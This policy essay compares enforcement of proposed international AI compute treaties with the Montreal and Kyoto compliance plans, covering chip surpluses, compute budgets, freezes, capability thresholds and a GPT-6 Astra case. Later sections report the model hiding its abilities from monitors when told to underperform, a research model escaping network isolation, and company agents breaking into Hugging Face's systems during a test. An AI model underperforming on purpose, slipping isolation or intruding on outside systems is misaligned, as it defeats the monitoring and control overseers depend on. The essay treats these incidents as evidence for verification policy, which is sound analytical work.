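The action must end when the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has stopped, when the target verifiably gives up or destroys its chips, or when the acting state decides that the threat has passed. A promise to scale down in steps would not be enough, because the target gets relief mainly for results that others can confirm. Similarly, North Korea must show compliance in its data before trade resumes.

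Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025 as precedents. The strikes are an awkward example because Iran's engineers kept their knowledge. Bombing a data centre would likewise achieve little if someone had already copied the model's weights elsewhere.

The draft is also weak against its two leading members, the United States and China. Either could block a challenge inspection on its own territory, because the Council must approve these inspections by consensus. It's less clear whether either could block a finding against itself, since the consensus rule covers "proactive" decisions, a term the draft doesn't define. The parties to the Montreal Protocol overrode Russia's objection in its own case. Article XII doesn't require the Council to approve an action in advance, only to review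 it. Against a small state, the Council could work through its measures in order. Between the United States and China, the collective measures might be unavailable, which would leave each with its own sanctions and forces.

Leaving the agreement would not free a state from these measures. Canada left Kyoto before anyone could judge its results, but a state leaving this agreement would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still face Protective Actions afterwards.

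### Stopping the run before the damage

Scher and colleagues' best argument for speed is their explanation of why they would not delay a pause. If governments stop a dangerous system before its training is complete, they need to supervise only training. Once the system exists, they must also control everyone who runs it, which takes far more intrusive methods. Nobody knows at what scale the danger begins, and Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable. On those premises, a state that is training a forbidden model can't reasonably ask for a year to finish.

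The cap that Scher and colleagues chose weakens the argument for a severe response. They picked 10^24 FLOP because they expect models below that level to be harmless with current algorithms and wanted a safety margin. A run 10 per cent over the cap is probably not dangerous in itself, so the parties could respond mildly to a small excess that the state admits. The margin won't last, though, since the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, according to an estimate they cite.

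Al Ramiah and colleagues propose enforcing limits through hardware, so that fewer breaches need a remedy. In one design, a tamper-proof device counts a chip's operations and halts a training run that is about to pass its cap. In another, each chip has a fixed allowance of operations. Once the allowance is used up, the chip shuts down or slows sharply until an authority issues a new licence. The authority could refuse a licence, for example if the chip had moved to a prohibited country.

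One proposal for violations that get through is to seize illicit chips and fine data centres, by analogy with collecting back taxes. The comparison doesn't hold for training because, unlike unpaid tax, which can be paid later, the computing operations used to train a model can't be returned.

The tamper-proof devices also aren't ready, and Al Ramiah and colleagues expect them to need several years of research. Licensing through software on existing chips could be available within a year, but a well-funded state might tamper with it or forge licences. A developer could also split one large run into many smaller ones, each under the cap.

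Miotti's draft relies on each state to stop its own developers. Article IV requires every government to have, and regularly test, an emergency plan to "swiftly detect and halt" dangerous AI development, for instance by stopping a run just before or just after it crosses the cap. Governments would write these plans before any breach, unlike return-to-compliance plans, which they write afterwards.

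His treaty bans the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above 10^24 FLOP. Because it bans possession, a state that let anyone keep a copy of such a system would be in breach until the copy was deleted. The ban also appears to cover models that developers trained before the treaty, and Article II gives no date for phasing them out. If so, many governments would be in breach on the first day. Scher and colleagues avoided this problem because they didn't think it was feasible to stop people from using models whose weights were already public.

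Miotti's draft treaty lists no penalties. States would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. They would settle disputes "by negotiation or by other peaceful means" and promise to negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce the rules. The Montreal Protocol had a similar gap when it was adopted in 1987, and its parties filled it within five years. The conference that Miotti's treaty requires at least once a year could do the same.

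### Doubtful evidence

Governments will often have to act on a whistleblower's hint or an odd test result instead of proof. For such cases Baker and colleagues list five responses, each harsher than the one before:

1. The inspecting side asks for an explanation.
2. It examines the suspicious site, company or staff more closely, for instance by sampling more chips.
3. It uses methods that the agreement normally rules out, up to reading the developer's code.
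4. It demands that some or all of the state's AI clusters switch off during the investigation.
5. The enforcing states impose part of a penalty, or impose a penalty with some probability.

The second step already gives a state a reason to keep good records, because a close examination takes up its time and money. The fifth step is meant for a state that commits many small violations without leaving proof of any. Suppose the penalty for a proven breach is 100, and each suspicious act leaves the other states 30 per cent sure that a breach occurred. If they punish only proven breaches, the state can repeat the act without penalty. If they impose a penalty of 30 each time, four suspicious acts bring a total of 120, more than the penalty for one proven breach. But an innocent state with four false alarms would also be penalised 120.

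False alarms are the best reason to proceed in steps. A rule of immediate removal would have punished Zambia for counting its refrigerants twice. The evidence on AI may be less reliable at first. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around most of the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress on them.

How long a state can take over these steps depends on the limit. Baker and colleagues are concerned with training runs that use thousands of chips for several months, so a week of questions would leave most of a run still to come. Scher and colleagues set a cap that a large cluster could reach in about a day, so inspectors would have to begin with the fourth step and ask questions while the machines were off. A wrongly accused company would lose some days of work, which could be expensive, but the other parties could compensate it.

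Baker and colleagues also suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement when the same device both monitors chips and can shut them down, whereas under Article XII one state can decide alone.

### Help for states that cannot police their firms

The remedies listed in Article XI include no help for a state in breach, although the draft requires a lot of work from governments. Each would have to find every cluster larger than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and bring it into a declared facility within 120 days. It would then have to update its register every 90 days and get approval before anyone moved AI chips. It would also be responsible for research that companies split between countries, such as when a firm in one state employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

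Some governments would fail to comply without meaning to. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared the verification and enforcement measures in eight proposals, leaving aside dispute resolution and penalties. They concluded that as dangerous training comes to need fewer chips, the search for hidden clusters will be the first control to fail. They consider satellites reliable only for sites of about 10,000 H100s or more. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. Of the rest, hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

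Help could also encourage governments to look for breaches and report them. The Montreal Protocol's narrow treatment of illegal production gives a ministry a reason not to look for unlicensed factories. The AI draft could have a similar effect, because Article IV obliges a government that discovers a forbidden run on its territory to report and halt it but offers nothing in return. A government that expects to lose hardware or face sanctions may prefer not to search its own data centres. It would have less to fear from reporting if it could instead expect inspectors, training and a dated plan for improving its controls.

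Scher and colleagues already accept dated steps for initially bringing chips under control. Under their appendix, governments would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, and would have until the second year for the rest. Governments could get outside help to find the chips. They could also buy the chips, or offer cheap electricity to owners who moved them into monitored facilities, somewhat as foreign donors paid Russia's chemical plants to close.

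The appendix's schedule conflicts with the 120-day deadline in Article V, which covers all clusters larger than 16 H100s. A government that followed the appendix exactly could be in breach of the article for more than a year. The other parties would then need an agreed way to treat a state that has missed the article's deadline but is keeping to the appendix's schedule, which is the situation return-to-compliance plans were made for.

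The main objection is that a state could run a secret project through a private firm and, when inspectors found it, blame the firm and ask for help with its licensing office. The other parties could reduce this risk by insisting that the cluster shut down at once, while giving the government months to repair its controls. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can cut the power to all the chips in one facility from a single point, so a weak administration could shut down a cluster as quickly as a strong one.

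## Plans for exceeding a compute limit

Whether other states can safely give a violator months to comply depends on which compute limit it broke. The violator may hold too many chips, use too much computing power in a year, or let a developer exceed the threshold for a single training run. A return-to-compliance plan can set benchmarks for each of these breaches, but meeting them does not always repair the damage.

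| Breach | What a benchmark would measure | Does meeting it undo the breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Too many chips | Chips still held above the limit | Yes for the chips, no for anything trained on them in the meantime |
| Too much computing in a year | Operations used in later years | Mostly, if the chips were running existing models |
| One training run above the threshold | Size of later runs | No, because the state keeps the model |

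The cases below are invented and rest on arithmetic.

### A surplus of 30,000 chips

Suppose a treaty caps the number of AI chips a state may hold, and inspectors find that one state is 30,000 H100-equivalents over the limit. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no such cap. It would let a state own any number of chips in monitored facilities, though its Executive Council could limit yearly chip production so that no state builds up a large stock and then withdraws. In Plan A, a 2026 scenario by Larsen and colleagues, countries limit how much computing hardware they make and auction the permits, according to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026).

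At about 10^15 useful operations a second each, 30,000 chips would reach the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP in roughly 9 hours. They would reach the lower cap on further training of older models, 10^23 FLOP, in less than an hour. Over a year they could perform about 9.5×10^26 operations, enough for almost 950 runs at the main cap.

The figure of 10^15 operations a second depends on the assumptions that an H100 works with 8-bit numbers and reaches half its top speed. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. It is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but which developers can use for much of a training run. In practice the chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and Scher and colleagues call their assumption of half speed "realistic but optimistic". With 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent of top speed, the surplus chips would need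 23 hours instead of 9.

The calculation also assumes that all 30,000 chips work together in one cluster. If the state had scattered them in groups of 1,000, each group would need about 12 days to reach the cap.

A plan modelled on those under the Montreal Protocol might allow a surplus of 20,000 chips next year, 10,000 the year after and none in the third year. In the second year, the remaining 10,000 chips could still reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours, and could do so more than 300 times that year. The surplus would have to shrink to about 32 chips before it could no longer reach the cap within a year. Halving a country's excess of ozone-depleting substances roughly halves the damage, but halving the chip surplus from 20,000 to 10,000 only lengthens a forbidden run from 14 hours to 28. Such a plan would therefore allow forbidden runs for nearly its whole length, unless the state first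 switched off the surplus chips and let inspectors seal them.

Permitted chips are as dangerous as surplus ones. A state with a legal stock of 500,000 H100-equivalents could reach the cap in about half an hour, so another 30,000 would hardly change what it can do. The danger therefore comes less from the number of chips than from chips that nobody supervises. If inspectors could reliably tell what every chip was doing, a surplus inside a monitored facility would be a modest problem, and reducing it gradually would be reasonable. They can't yet do this, so for now it is safest to assume that a running surplus chip may be training something.

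### A yearly computing budget

A treaty could instead limit the total number of operations a state performs in a year. This would most resemble the ozone limits, but the major AI treaty drafts don't include it. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) comes closest. It proposes giving companies computing allowances that they could save or sell, with the aim of rewarding efficiency. One version covers only inference, meaning the use of finished models.

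Suppose the budget is 10^27 FLOP a year and a state uses 1.6×10^27. If the state used the extra computing to answer users' questions with existing models, the excess ended with the year, and annual benchmarks of 1.4, 1.2 and 1.0×10^27 would work much as they do for refrigerants.

Kyoto's rule would also fit this case. Multiplying the excess of 0.6×10^27 by 1.3 gives a deduction of 0.78×10^27. Taking all of it from one year would leave the state with 0.22×10^27, and its companies would have to turn away most of their users. Spreading it over three years would leave 0.74×10^27 each year, which a government might manage.

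A state could meet every benchmark for its yearly total and still train forbidden models, because a run of 10^24 FLOP uses only a thousandth of this budget. Measurement errors make this worse. One method that Baker and colleagues describe, compute accounting, compares the total work a data centre has declared with an estimate from power meters and similar sensors. An error in that estimate of only 1 per cent of the yearly budget would equal ten runs at the cap. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published study of how often power readings would wrongly suggest a training run.

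A yearly compute budget alone is better suited to goals such as saving electricity than to preventing dangerous models, so it would need a separate limit on training runs.

### One run at three times the cap

Some developers that exceed the cap of 10^24 FLOP on training a model would do so by honest mistake. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, training compute is either the number of operations performed or their equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. A firm that performs 1.6×10^24 operations with 8-bit numbers might count each as half a 16-bit operation and report 0.8×10^24, when it has in fact exceeded the cap by 60 per cent.

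A declining schedule makes little sense here, because a state has no technical need to keep training oversized models. If the other parties allowed it a run of 2×10^24 FLOP next year and one of 10^24 the year after, they would be permitting it to break the cap a second time. The second model might also be better than the first. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling to a third each year, a run of 2×10^24 FLOP next year would produce a model as capable as a run of 6×10^24 would today. The draft bans the research behind these gains, which would slow them, but few people would expect it to stop them completely.

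Under Kyoto's deduction, which looks stricter, the state would lose one day's use of its cluster and keep the model. The excess is 2×10^24 FLOP, so with the 30% surcharge the state would lose 2.6×10^24 FLOP from a future budget. The 30,000 chips in the earlier example could do that much work in 24 hours. The draft caps each run separately, so the parties would have to create a training budget to deduct this from. If they allowed the state 10^25 FLOP of training a year, it would have 7.4×10^24 left.

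Raising the surcharge would not solve this. If a country emits a tonne of carbon dioxide too much, emitting a tonne less later roughly offsets it, because the total in the atmosphere ends up about the same. But using less compute next year does nothing to a model trained this year, so a remedy has to deal with the copies of the model's weights. A large surcharge could still deter developers from exceeding the cap, but it would act as a fine and would not restore compliance.

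If inspectors discover a run before it reaches the cap, the state can still comply by halting it. Under the draft, the run may then resume only if the coalition's technical body approves. Developers regularly save copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, so that they do not lose weeks of work in a crash. Someone with the latest checkpoint could continue the run on another cluster, so the state would have to account for its checkpoints as well as its chips.

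### Freeze first, then a schedule

The dated schedule is still useful if the dangerous activity stops before the schedule begins. The draft by Scher and colleagues already requires such a stop in several places. A state must halt oversized runs, and it must keep AI hardware switched off if inspectors cannot be sure how it is being used. A chip factory that nobody can track must stop making AI chips until tracking works. The draft lacks dates for the steps that follow and a penalty for missing each one.

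A plan that supplied both for the surplus of 30,000 chips might look like this. The deadlines run from when the other parties notify the state. The steps draw on rules in the draft, but most of the dates and all the penalties are illustrative.

| Deadline | The state must | Others check | If the state misses the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | Cut the power to the surplus chips | Power readings, inspectors on site | All parties stop selling it AI chips |
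| 3 days | Let inspectors seal the power connections and store the network cables elsewhere | Seals and cameras | The parties add trade sanctions |
| 10 days | List every surplus chip with its location and serial number | Manufacturers' sales records | Inspectors do the count at the state's expense |
| 30 days | Propose a destination for each chip: a monitored facility, another party or destruction | The coalition's technical body approves each transfer | The technical body decides for it |
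| 75 days | Move or destroy half of the chips | Inspectors watch the transfers and issue certificates of destruction | It loses the right to keep any of the rest |
| 120 days | Move or destroy the rest | A final inspection | Inspectors destroy what is left |

The first deadline has to be shorter than 9 hours, because the surplus chips could reach the cap in that time. The draft allows 36 hours for acknowledging a complaint, which would be too long. In 36 hours the chips could perform about 3.9×10^24 operations, almost enough for four runs at the cap.

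Later steps can take longer because chips can't compute without power. The sealed chips resemble declared stocks of chemical weapons, which the other parties tolerated for years because they knew where the weapons were. Chips above a limit on unsupervised clusters could go to a monitored facility. If the treaty instead caps a state's total holdings, moving chips within the country would not reduce the total, so the state would have to sell or destroy the excess.

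The draft requires a state to announce a transfer of AI chips at least 14 days ahead and allows inspectors to watch. A broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction, so a state cannot meet a benchmark by writing off hardware that it later repairs. Reselling parts requires permission.

The state would have its own reasons to finish quickly. At 2025 prices, 30,000 H100s cost about $940 million. If they stay useful for four years, they lose roughly $640,000 in value each idle day, or $77 million over 120 days. At the same rate, a false alarm that cut power for five days would waste about $3.2 million of chip life, although the owner's lost business could cost much more. The other parties could promise to cover both losses after a false alarm, which would make it easier to demand a freeze before anyone has established a breach.

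In return, a state that kept to the schedule would need protection like the Montreal Protocol's good-standing clause. The draft lets other states use force against a suspected superintelligence project, and a government that has cut the power and admitted inspectors needs assurance that it won't be attacked. The protection should lapse as soon as the state breaks a seal. A halt to chip sales, like Kyoto's eligibility suspension, should end only when inspectors confirm the result.

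Naming the penalties in advance avoids some of the delay seen in the North Korean case. The other parties should also be able to impose each penalty without the help of the state being penalized. Stopping chip sales meets that test for most countries. According to Scher and colleagues, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and almost all AI chips depend on them. The threat is weaker against China, which is building its own supply chain, and it would be hard to use against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. For those two countries, the schedule's effect would depend largely on each believing that if it stopped complying, the other would too.

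### What inspectors can switch off and seal today

Many proposals for controlling AI hardware depend on technology that does not exist yet. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) concludes that most plans for a halt rely on measures with low technical readiness. For example, it gives a low rating to checking that new chips contain working control mechanisms and a high rating to verifying that a chip factory has shut down.

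The freeze mostly needs mature methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to carry it out. The operator can disconnect a whole data centre from the grid and its backup supply. Outsiders can confirm this from the site's power draw, as long as they know about any generators there, and perhaps from thermal images. Alternatively, the operator can unplug only certain chips or servers, and inspectors can confirm this in person or by camera. The second method matters when a building also holds ordinary servers that hospitals or banks use. Such shared buildings are one reason drafters want AI chips in separate facilities.

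The power readings would be easy to interpret for 30,000 chips. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so switching them all off would cut demand by at least 21 megawatts, not counting cooling.

Ansari rated 20 ways of controlling AI hardware on a four-point scale from usable now to speculative. Site inspections and rough power monitoring are usable now. Registries that follow each chip from factory to destruction need some engineering but no new science. Operation counters and off-switches built into chips still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would be in use about 4 years after that.

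A plan for a breach in the next few years therefore can't rely on switching off chips remotely. It also can't use one of the more promising ways of tracking them, which works only when the chips have power. Software on a chip can prove the chip's rough location by how quickly it responds to a signal from a server at a known place, since no signal travels faster than light.

The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. A seal shows that someone has opened a door, but doesn't prevent it. Ansari argues that AI agreements should likewise aim to make tampering with hardware detectable instead of trying to make it impossible.

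Inspectors also have to learn quickly when a seal on AI chips is broken. Monthly visits would be enough for a tank of heavy water, but not for a cluster that can reach the cap in 9 hours. Cameras would have to send pictures continuously, and someone would have to act within an hour or two if the pictures stopped. Storing the network cables elsewhere would give the inspectors more time, because the chips cannot work together on one large model without fast connections, and rewiring 30,000 of them would probably take days at least. Shipping the chips abroad, as Iran did with its surplus heavy water, would be safer, but a government would resist handing over nearly a billion dollars' worth of hardware.

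Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as the reliable last resort for any supervised facility. Checking that a machine is off is much simpler than checking that it does only permitted work. For instance, Baker and colleagues still list tamper-proof enclosures for monitoring equipment as an open research problem. No treaty body has sealed a data centre, so the practical difficulties are unknown.

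The freeze cannot be applied to chips that nobody has found. Satellites would probably find the 30,000 surplus chips if they were all in one building, but might miss them if they were split into groups of 7,500 in four buildings. National statistics would not reveal them either. If a country has 3 million chips, a count accurate to within 1 per cent could be off by 30,000.

### Late registers and weak licensing

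Ordinary plans, without a freeze, suit administrative breaches where nothing suggests a forbidden run. A state might miss the 120-day deadline for registering its clusters, submit an incomplete list, or lack the laws and staff to control its own companies. Benchmarks can measure progress on each of these, and meeting them undoes most of the breach, since a late register is as useful as a punctual one if nobody misused the chips in the meantime.

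How much time a state can have depends on the size of its unregistered clusters. For each size, the table compares the time a cluster needs to reach the cap with the date by which Scher and colleagues would have governments register it under their staged schedule.

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registration due |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
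| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For benchmarks of 10,000 chips or fewer, each deadline falls at about the time a cluster of exactly that size could finish a forbidden run. Clusters between the benchmark sizes could finish before their deadlines. For example, a cluster of 9,000 chips has until day 10 but could reach the cap in 31 hours.

A plan for late registration could follow the same rule. Its benchmarks should limit the size of the largest unregistered cluster. If they set a percentage of clusters instead, a government could register 90 per cent, all small, and leave out the largest. A state might promise to have no unregistered cluster above 1,000 chips after 10 days, none above 100 after three months and none above 16 after a year. Clusters of more than 1,000 chips would have to stay switched off until registered. If a cluster had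 run unregistered for long enough to exceed the cap, its owner would also have to show what it had been computing, for example with job logs and billing records.

Incomplete inventories are likely even in countries with capable governments. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, which looked only for large facilities, has located only about 15 per cent of the world's leading AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. To give governments a reason to look for hidden chips, an AI plan could borrow the Montreal Protocol's leniency towards seized smuggled gas and count newly found chips as progress, provided that the government disconnects and reports them within a few days.

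Governments can look for such chips by comparing declarations with several years of sales records from chip makers and server companies. Scher and colleagues also suggest buying broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs and resells them.

Weak licensing takes the longest to repair. The closest precedent is Kyoto's plans for national emission systems, which typically took less than a year. An AI plan could require a law on reporting clusters within three months, a working register of chip sales within six, and identity checks on cloud companies' large customers within nine. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, already record who used which chips and for how long so they can bill customers.

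Ansari considers customer checks technically simple for a single company, but a customer whom one company turns away can divide the work among several others or go to a country that doesn't check. The last benchmark in such a plan should therefore be a test in which inspectors pose as a customer, try to rent enough chips from several companies to pass the reporting threshold, and see whether the licensing office notices.

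## Plans for exceeding a capability limit

Inspectors can count chips without switching them on, but someone has to test an AI model to learn whether it exceeds a capability threshold, and that can happen only once the model exists. Even a careful developer may accidentally exceed the threshold and find out weeks later.

Some AI companies set such thresholds for themselves. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important computer systems and write working attacks on them without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. The definition does not specify how many systems count as "many".

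### A limit without a quantity

In September 2026 OpenAI placed its new model, GPT-6 Astra, at the Critical level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much test results depend on the testers. OpenAI's own specialists gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, web access and up to 64 helper agents. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the specialists then found that the browser version they had supplied lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break the official release. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra without access to the public internet and saw successful attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases, but none on fully hardened targets. A treaty body that relied on Irregular alone might have found no breach, and one that stopped the browser test after a day would have recorded that Astra failed to break the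 browser.

OpenAI treats capability test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. Passing a test therefore proves that a model has an ability, but failing is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Under the Montreal Protocol, parties can use the same customs data to detect a breach and later to confirm that it has ended. With a capability threshold, they can establish a breach fairly firmly but can never be quite sure that the model has returned to compliance.

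Refusals also make the results harder to interpret. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and a model earns no points for a question it declines. On one of OpenAI's tests of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63 per cent, below the expert level of 80. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score was 90. The model's real ability lies somewhere between these scores, so whether it is judged to exceed the expert level depends on how testers treat refusals. For its hardest biology tests, OpenAI also used a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse dangerous requests. Inspectors would need a helpful-only version too, so a plan would have to cover at least two sets of weights.

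A plan can sensibly reduce, in steps, the number of people who may use the model, the number of copies of its weights and the number of sites that hold them. Test scores are not suitable benchmarks. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in one of Irregular's test sets, so a plan could require a score of 60 after three months and 34, the score of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after six. But one of the flaws Astra exploited lets a stranger read and change any data in a widely used cloud database. A model that lost fifty other abilities but could still exploit that flaw would be only slightly less dangerous.

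### Five remedies and what outsiders can check

As with surplus chips, the dangerous use would have to stop before any schedule began. After that, a state has five main ways to deal with the model.

| Step | What outsiders can check | What they cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict access | How the public version responds | What staff and chosen customers can do |
| Secure the weights | Encryption and access records at known sites | Whether anyone copied the weights earlier |
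| Remove the ability by further training | Whether cheap retraining restores it | Whether more effort would, or whether the original survives |
| Retest | Scores of the version they receive | Abilities that their tests did not bring out |
| Delete the weights | That a particular disk is blank | That no copy exists elsewhere |

Restricting access is the fastest remedy. A developer can do it at once if the model runs only on its own servers, but not if it has published the weights. Inspectors can check the restriction by sending forbidden requests from an ordinary account. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, including writing code that demonstrates an attack. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests OpenAI designed to get around these limits, and the company relies on separate filters to catch the rest. But inspectors can test only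 the access their own account has. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky and looser ones to selected security testers. A government agency could have unrestricted use of the model without any outward sign.

Securing the weights comes closest to sealing a chip. OpenAI encrypts Astra's saved copies and limits who can open them. A treaty could go further and split the decryption key, so that the model runs only if the state and the inspectors each enter their part. No treaty body has tried this, and it would protect only encrypted copies. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Running it would take about 1,000 gigabytes of chip memory. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, and the draft by Scher and colleagues allows a group of that size to operate outside monitored facilities. Those chips could serve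 only a few users, but that is enough for a cyberattack.

Unlearning, which means removing an ability by further training, has a poor record. In 2024 Jakub Łucki and colleagues recovered most of the hazardous knowledge in a model that had undergone unlearning by training it on ten unrelated examples. The same year, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger restored 88 per cent of a model's original accuracy on facts it had supposedly lost by retraining it only on other facts. In 2025 Zora Che and colleagues needed at most 16 steps of further training to undo the best methods then available. These experiments used openly available models much weaker than Astra, and better methods may exist by now, but the results suggest that unlearning mostly hides knowledge and leaves it in the weights.

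Leaving the knowledge out from the start works better. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered texts on dangerous biology out of the training data, and their small models then resisted 10,000 steps of training on such texts. The models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied with the question. A state already over the limit would have to train a new model to use this remedy. It would also be harder to apply to hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

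Inspectors could check unlearning by trying to reverse it and reporting how much that cost. A plan could then set a benchmark such as "no recovery with less than a million dollars' worth of computing". Inspectors would need the model's weights to run this test, and a government would be very reluctant to hand them over. The test would also provide no information about any copy of the model from before unlearning.

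Retesting has the same lower-bound problem, and deliberate cheating makes it worse. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform, the model could do so without being detected by the company's monitors. OpenAI found this only in tests where it had asked for evasion, so it isn't evidence that Astra does so unprompted. But a state that wanted its model to pass could give the same instruction. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the model they tested is the one in use. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate task, and the chip-level tools for it are not yet reliable. A model that fails to break into a network in March may also succeed in September with better software around it, so the last benchmark would have to be a recurring test.

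Outsiders can verify only part of a deletion. Computer scientists have a method for proving that a single device is blank. The inspector sends it as much random data as its memory can hold and asks for all of it back, which the device can return only by overwriting whatever was there. This method can't rule out a second copy on a disk the inspector doesn't know about. For that the parties would depend on interviews, whistleblowers and spies, and Baker and colleagues note that how well whistleblowing works depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

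Deleting the weights also leaves behind what the model has produced. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said that a later model had helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. Of these flaws, 588 were previously unknown. After a deletion, the developers would also still know how they had trained the model, much as Iran's engineers kept what they had learned about centrifuges.

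### How OpenAI handled Astra

The nearest real case is voluntary and concerns one company in one country. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it could not "rule out" Critical capabilities in Astra, which it was still developing. Its framework required it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue under closer monitoring. It promised tests by government agencies and outside safety organisations, but gave no dates.

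On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a broader slowdown. It had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had never before paused development over safety concerns. The two-week pause was partly a response to a July cybersecurity test in which other OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the framework's capability threshold was not the only reason for it.

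OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning, and at first limited the advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

A plan under the Montreal Protocol ends when the country is back under its limit, whereas Astra stayed over OpenAI's threshold and went on sale. That threshold triggers extra safeguards and was never meant as a ceiling. The equivalent under the Protocol would be to let Saint Vincent go on importing 1.8 times its limit after it had fitted better leak detectors. A treaty could also use thresholds in this way. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring a developer to deal with any unmanageable risk found in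 testing, and to show in further tests that it has done so, before large-scale release.

OpenAI also set its own conditions. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The 2025 framework contains no detailed safeguards for the Critical level, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level. On 18 August, when Astra may already have reached it, OpenAI was still announcing a revision. The Montreal Protocol's Implementation Committee also settles the details after a breach, but the country concerned cannot approve its own plan.

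The framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, then announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. This is understandable for a company that cannot restrain its competitors, but among treaty members it would let one state's breach loosen the limits on the others. An enforceable plan is supposed to make such loosening unnecessary.

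Outside testers at Irregular checked some of Astra's abilities, but OpenAI itself decided whether the safeguards were good enough to resume training and release the model. The next month, on 20 September, a research model in training got around OpenAI's network isolation through a configuration flaw and gained limited internet access. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. The incident gave some reason to want a second opinion, though outside inspectors might have missed the flaw too. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new safety reviews at each stage of development and said that the company was holding back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's own bodies still oversee these decisions.

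The lack of dates is easier to defend. In an ozone plan, a deadline restricts how long a country may exceed its limit. A date for ending a safety pause would instead press the company to resume whether or not the controls were ready, so it was reasonable to make the restart depend on conditions. OpenAI could still have set deadlines for its own duties, such as the day by which outside testers would report. An international body would need those deadlines to notice a delay.

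### Admitting an accidental overshoot

Supporters argue that plans for capability breaches would encourage developers to admit accidents. The developer is the first, and often the only one, to know about a breach. How much it finds depends on how hard it looks, so a company that expects to lose its model if it reports a breach could stop the browser test after a day and truthfully report that it had found none.

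Suppose a model is worth 100 to its developer and inspectors would discover a concealed breach one time in five. If the parties require deletion, a developer that admits the breach loses 100. A developer that hides it loses, on average, a fifth of the model's value plus a fifth of the penalty, so the penalty has to exceed 400 before admitting the breach is the better choice. If a plan lets the developer keep a restricted version worth 70, it loses only 30 by admitting the breach, and a penalty of just over 50 is enough.

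Critics reply that this arrangement rewards the breach. A developer that exceeds the limit and admits it ends up with 70, while one that stays safely under the limit gets 50. Other developers will notice, exceed the limit deliberately and call it an accident. To remove the reward, the restricted version must be worth less than 50. A developer then loses more than 50 by admitting a breach, so the penalty for hiding one has to exceed 150. The parties can therefore offer only limited leniency, and they need a credible penalty for concealment in any case.

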